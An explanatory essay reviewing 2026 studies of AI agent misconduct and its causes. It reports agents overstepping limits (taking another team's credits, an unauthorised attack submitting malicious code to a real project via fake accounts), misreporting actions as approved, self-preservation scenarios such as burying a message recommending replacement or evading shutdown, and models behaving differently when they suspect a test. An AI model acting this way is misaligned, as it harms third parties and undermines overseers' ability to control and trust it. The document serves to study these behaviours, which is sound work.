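Agents that broke the rules mostly tried to follow them first. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found 83 cases in which the logs showed an agent taking a shortcut to complete the task. In 74 of these the agent had tried the official route, and in 69 it had opened the relevant policy before acting. When the budget task had no honest solution, GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team and wrote that finance would sort it out later, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. Some agents also misdescribed their actions. For example, Gemini 3 Flash called an unauthorised transfer "finance-approved", though a false statement like this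 doesn't prove that the agent meant to deceive.

Small changes to the setup could prevent much of this. In a follow-up with the two Gemini models and the three most affected tasks, agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official route was blocked. Adding either a reminder of the policy or an approved way to report being stuck reduced this to 4 of 18.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues conclude that instrumental incentives partly explain the behaviour, but they found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users. The agents took credits and kept machines running to finish assigned work, and an agent can show this kind of instrumental convergence without having a goal that lasts beyond the task.

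### Which features of a situation matter

*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) studied the causes of such behaviour on a larger scale, with 628,653 samples from 23 models in 11 settings where the model could act against people's wishes. In one setting, an assistant that ranks messages for a chief executive can bury a message recommending that the company discontinue the assistant. Other models judged the results against a description of misconduct specific to each setting.

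The researchers varied 12 features of the settings independently. Six were strategic, meaning that they should matter to an agent pursuing a goal: whether it had a stated goal, whether its goal conflicted with people's, whether it faced a threat such as replacement, whether people would review its actions, whether misconduct would achieve anything, and whether its reasoning was private. The other six included instructions to act independently, irrelevant filler text and the date. An equation combined their effects:

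ln(P / (1 − P)) = b + c₁(F₁) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂)

P is the probability of misconduct, b is a baseline, and each c is the effect of one feature. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, so each feature multiplies the odds by some amount. A feature that doubles the odds raises a 5% rate to about 9.5% and a 50% rate to about 67%.

The researchers measured how much each group of features improved the equation's fit to the data. If the strategic features alone improve the fit by S, the other features alone by N, and all twelve together by T, the strategic share is (S − N + T)/2T. For example, improvements of 60, 50 and 100 give a strategic share of 55%. Strategic features accounted for slightly over half of the explained variation on average, and for 30% to 70% in most models. Their share showed no clear trend as models became more capable.

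A stated goal and a conflict with people's goals had some of the largest effects. When either had a clear effect, it increased misconduct 92% of the time. Explicit instructions against misconduct and instructions about acting independently also had large effects. Threats to the AI had less consistent effects.

Whether misconduct would work made little difference to how the models behaved. This is hard to explain as strategy, because an assistant trying to avoid replacement has no reason to bury a message if doing so wouldn't help. Järviniemi and colleagues see this as some evidence that models respond more to salient parts of the story than to consequences. But they say their descriptions of whether misconduct would work were subtler than those of the threats and conflicts, and they don't know whether the models understood them as intended.

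*Instrumental Choices* found nearly the opposite. When the shortcut was no longer useful, the number of cases fell from 17 to 1. This may be because the shortcuts there helped with the assigned task, whereas in several settings of *Propensity Inference* the misconduct would have protected or expanded the AI itself. Models' behavior may depend heavily on what helps them finish a task and much less on what helps them survive. That would fit training that rewards completed tasks, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to establish it.

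More capable models were more sensitive to goal conflicts. This was the most consistent trend across models, but it may have a harmless explanation. The effect was especially large for recent Claude models in a test where the user asked for an email opposing a purchase of computer chips. When goals conflicted, those models often asked the user for clarification instead of sending the email, which counted as misconduct because the decision was urgent.

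The first versions of the settings in *Propensity Inference* typically produced no misconduct, so the researchers altered them until some appeared. The absolute rates therefore do not estimate how often models misbehave in normal use. The researchers tested the alterations on random combinations of features and randomly chosen models, to avoid building in the effects they wanted to measure. Researchers who find no misconduct may have little to analyse. For example, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage of safety research by four frontier models working as coding assistants.

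### Changes during reinforcement learning

If agents break rules because it helps them succeed, training that rewards success might make them break rules more often. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, looked for this effect in OLMo-3-7B-Think, a version of the open model Olmo 3. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer, as it can in mathematics and coding.

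Researchers gave 16 checkpoints the same 76 written scenarios on themes such as evading shutdown, copying oneself and hiding unwanted behaviour. GPT-4o scored each response from 0 to 1 for such reasoning, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as an instance of it.

| Stage of training | Share of scenarios with a case |
|---|---|
| After imitating example answers | 25.0% |
| After learning from preferences between answers | 38.2% |
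| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| End of reinforcement learning | 11.8% |

The final model produced fewer cases than the version before preference training, with 13 scenarios no longer producing a case and 3 starting to. The paper's abstract and body give slightly different p-values for the decline, but all are between 0.009 and 0.03, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The decline remained after Alparslan and colleagues adjusted for prompts with openly harmful wording. In preliminary results for a version with 32 billion parameters, the rate fell from 35.5% to 22.4%.

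The earlier rise is harder to interpret. Most of it came from preference training, before reinforcement learning began, and the further increase to the peak was six scenarios. The rise also depends heavily on which model judges the responses. When Gemini 2.0 Flash scored the same responses, it agreed with GPT-4o on 68.75% of them on average, but on only 55% at the peak. GPT-4o found cases in 35 of the 76 scenarios at the peak, so a second judge whose verdicts were unrelated to GPT-4o's would still have agreed with it on 46% to 54% of them.

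Agreement rose to 88% for the final model, but this isn't strong evidence that the judges recognised the same behaviour. GPT-4o found only nine cases at that stage, so a judge that found none would also have agreed on 88% of the responses. Alparslan and colleagues advise caution about the absolute rates. They also limited responses to 1,024 tokens (short pieces of text), which may have cut off some of the model's reasoning. If training made that reasoning longer, the limit could explain part of the decline.

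The study is therefore weak evidence about how far reinforcement learning changes such behaviour, though it does count against the idea that this training always increases it. The responses were also only text. A model that writes a plan to avoid shutdown in answer to a scenario may not carry one out, and a model that writes nothing of the kind may still disable a control that gets in its way. (The growing reward-seeking in o3 is compatible with this result, because a model can try to please its grader without trying to survive.)

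### An attack on a real software project

In a July 2026 test, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) set several models a cybersecurity challenge, with access to the open internet and some safety filters off. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of 122 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Nine of these were among the 43 runs of Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

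In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project unrelated to the challenge and used fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that the project did not accept the code and that the institute found no evidence of real-world harm. Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty".

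In its reasoning, Mythos 5 had referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026) replayed the episode in a simulation to find out whether this mistake explained the attack. On long tasks, an agent periodically replaces its record of earlier work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and inserted up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it directly about the situation.

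When given about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

The clarifications changed what Mythos 5 said but not what it did, whereas the explicit prohibition stopped most of the attacks. A false belief that the maintainer was simulated therefore does not fully explain its conduct. The model could identify the harm when asked, but did not act on this during the task. The prohibition seems to have worked mainly because it was an instruction, since the summary already contained the facts that made the attack wrong.

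Mythos 5 was not the only model to behave this way. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack under conditions in which they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. Only Opus 5.5 never attacked. The size of the gap between what the models said and what they did depends on the wording of the question. When the researchers instead asked whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap for only three models.

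Järviniemi and colleagues describe Mythos 5's thinking as motivated reasoning. The model took a file for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. The researchers found 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They think the likely motive was to complete the assigned task, and suggest that training may have favoured reasoning that reaches convenient conclusions. Their evidence for this is indirect, since they had no access to details of the training.

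In this case, Mythos 5 acted coherently within the task but not across contexts. Its values depended on context in a way that made it more dangerous, and a questionnaire about harming strangers would have made it look safer than it was. The case also supports one part of Carlsmith's argument, that an objective can lead a system to seek unauthorised access when that access is useful. It doesn't show that Mythos 5 seeks lasting power, because the access was for solving a puzzle it had been assigned.

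To see whether other situations produced similar attacks, the researchers simulated 100 different cybersecurity challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. These rates reflect more than restraint. When GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 stopped short, they mostly cited practical obstacles, whereas the other models mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5 might therefore have attacked if the attack had been easier.

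### What would separate the explanations

One explanation of these results is that particular situations trigger misconduct, rather than a standing drive. Two findings support this: cases were concentrated in a few models and tasks, and *Propensity Inference* found that whether misconduct would work had only a small effect on how models acted. UK AISI also found that attempts to cheat on its cybersecurity tests neither rose nor fell clearly with capability, and suggests that each model's training has a large influence. If particular situations are the cause, developers may be able to remove the triggers one at a time, although they would first have to find them.

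But an instrumental drive should also depend on the situation. An agent that seeks access only as a means to its goal would follow the rules while the official route was open and break them when it was blocked, which is the main pattern in *Instrumental Choices*. The low rates of rule-breaking in ordinary conditions are therefore poor evidence that the drive is absent.

Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. In the simulated challenges, Mythos 5 considered the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs. Newer Claude models considered it much more often and attacked much less. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of being tested explains the drop in attacks. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs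 of test awareness in only 11 of their 1,680 logs, but a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

Suspicion can also make a model behave worse. A model that thinks someone is testing its values has a reason to behave well, but one that merely thinks its surroundings are fake may see no harm in an attack. In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tools were returning fabricated results, so its 32% attack rate could overstate how often it would attack real people. That possibility is not very reassuring, because Mythos 5 attacked a real person while describing the target as simulated.

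A better experiment would make the same extra access available to agents in three conditions, with the same wording and no permission to take it. The access would help with the current task in the first condition, help only with later work in the second, and be useless in the third. The explanations predict different choices across these conditions.

| Explanation | Useful for the current task | Useful only later | Useless |
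|---|---|---|---|
| A cue in the situation triggers the behaviour | Takes it | Takes it | Takes it |
| The agent wants only to finish its current task | Takes it | Leaves it | Leaves it |
| The agent has a standing aim that access would serve | Takes it | Takes it | Leaves it |

In one version of *Instrumental Choices*, the shortcut was permitted but useless, and agents took it in only one of 210 runs. That counts against a general habit of grabbing resources. It is little evidence about whether the model has a lasting aim of its own, because the simulated workplaces ended with the task and the agent had no later work to save anything for. To test for such an aim, researchers would need to give agents lasting memory and accounts, and repeat the experiment with unrelated assigned goals, since an aim that belonged to the model should appear under all of them.

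Investigators would also have to vary the signs of a test separately from the usefulness of the access. If agents have a standing aim that they hide when they suspect a test, they should take access for later use more often as those signs disappear. This may be difficult to test in a model like GPT-6 Astra, which so often concludes that its surroundings are fake. For such models, records of agents doing ordinary work may be more informative than another simulation, if investigators can tell from the records whether the access an agent took was useful for its task.
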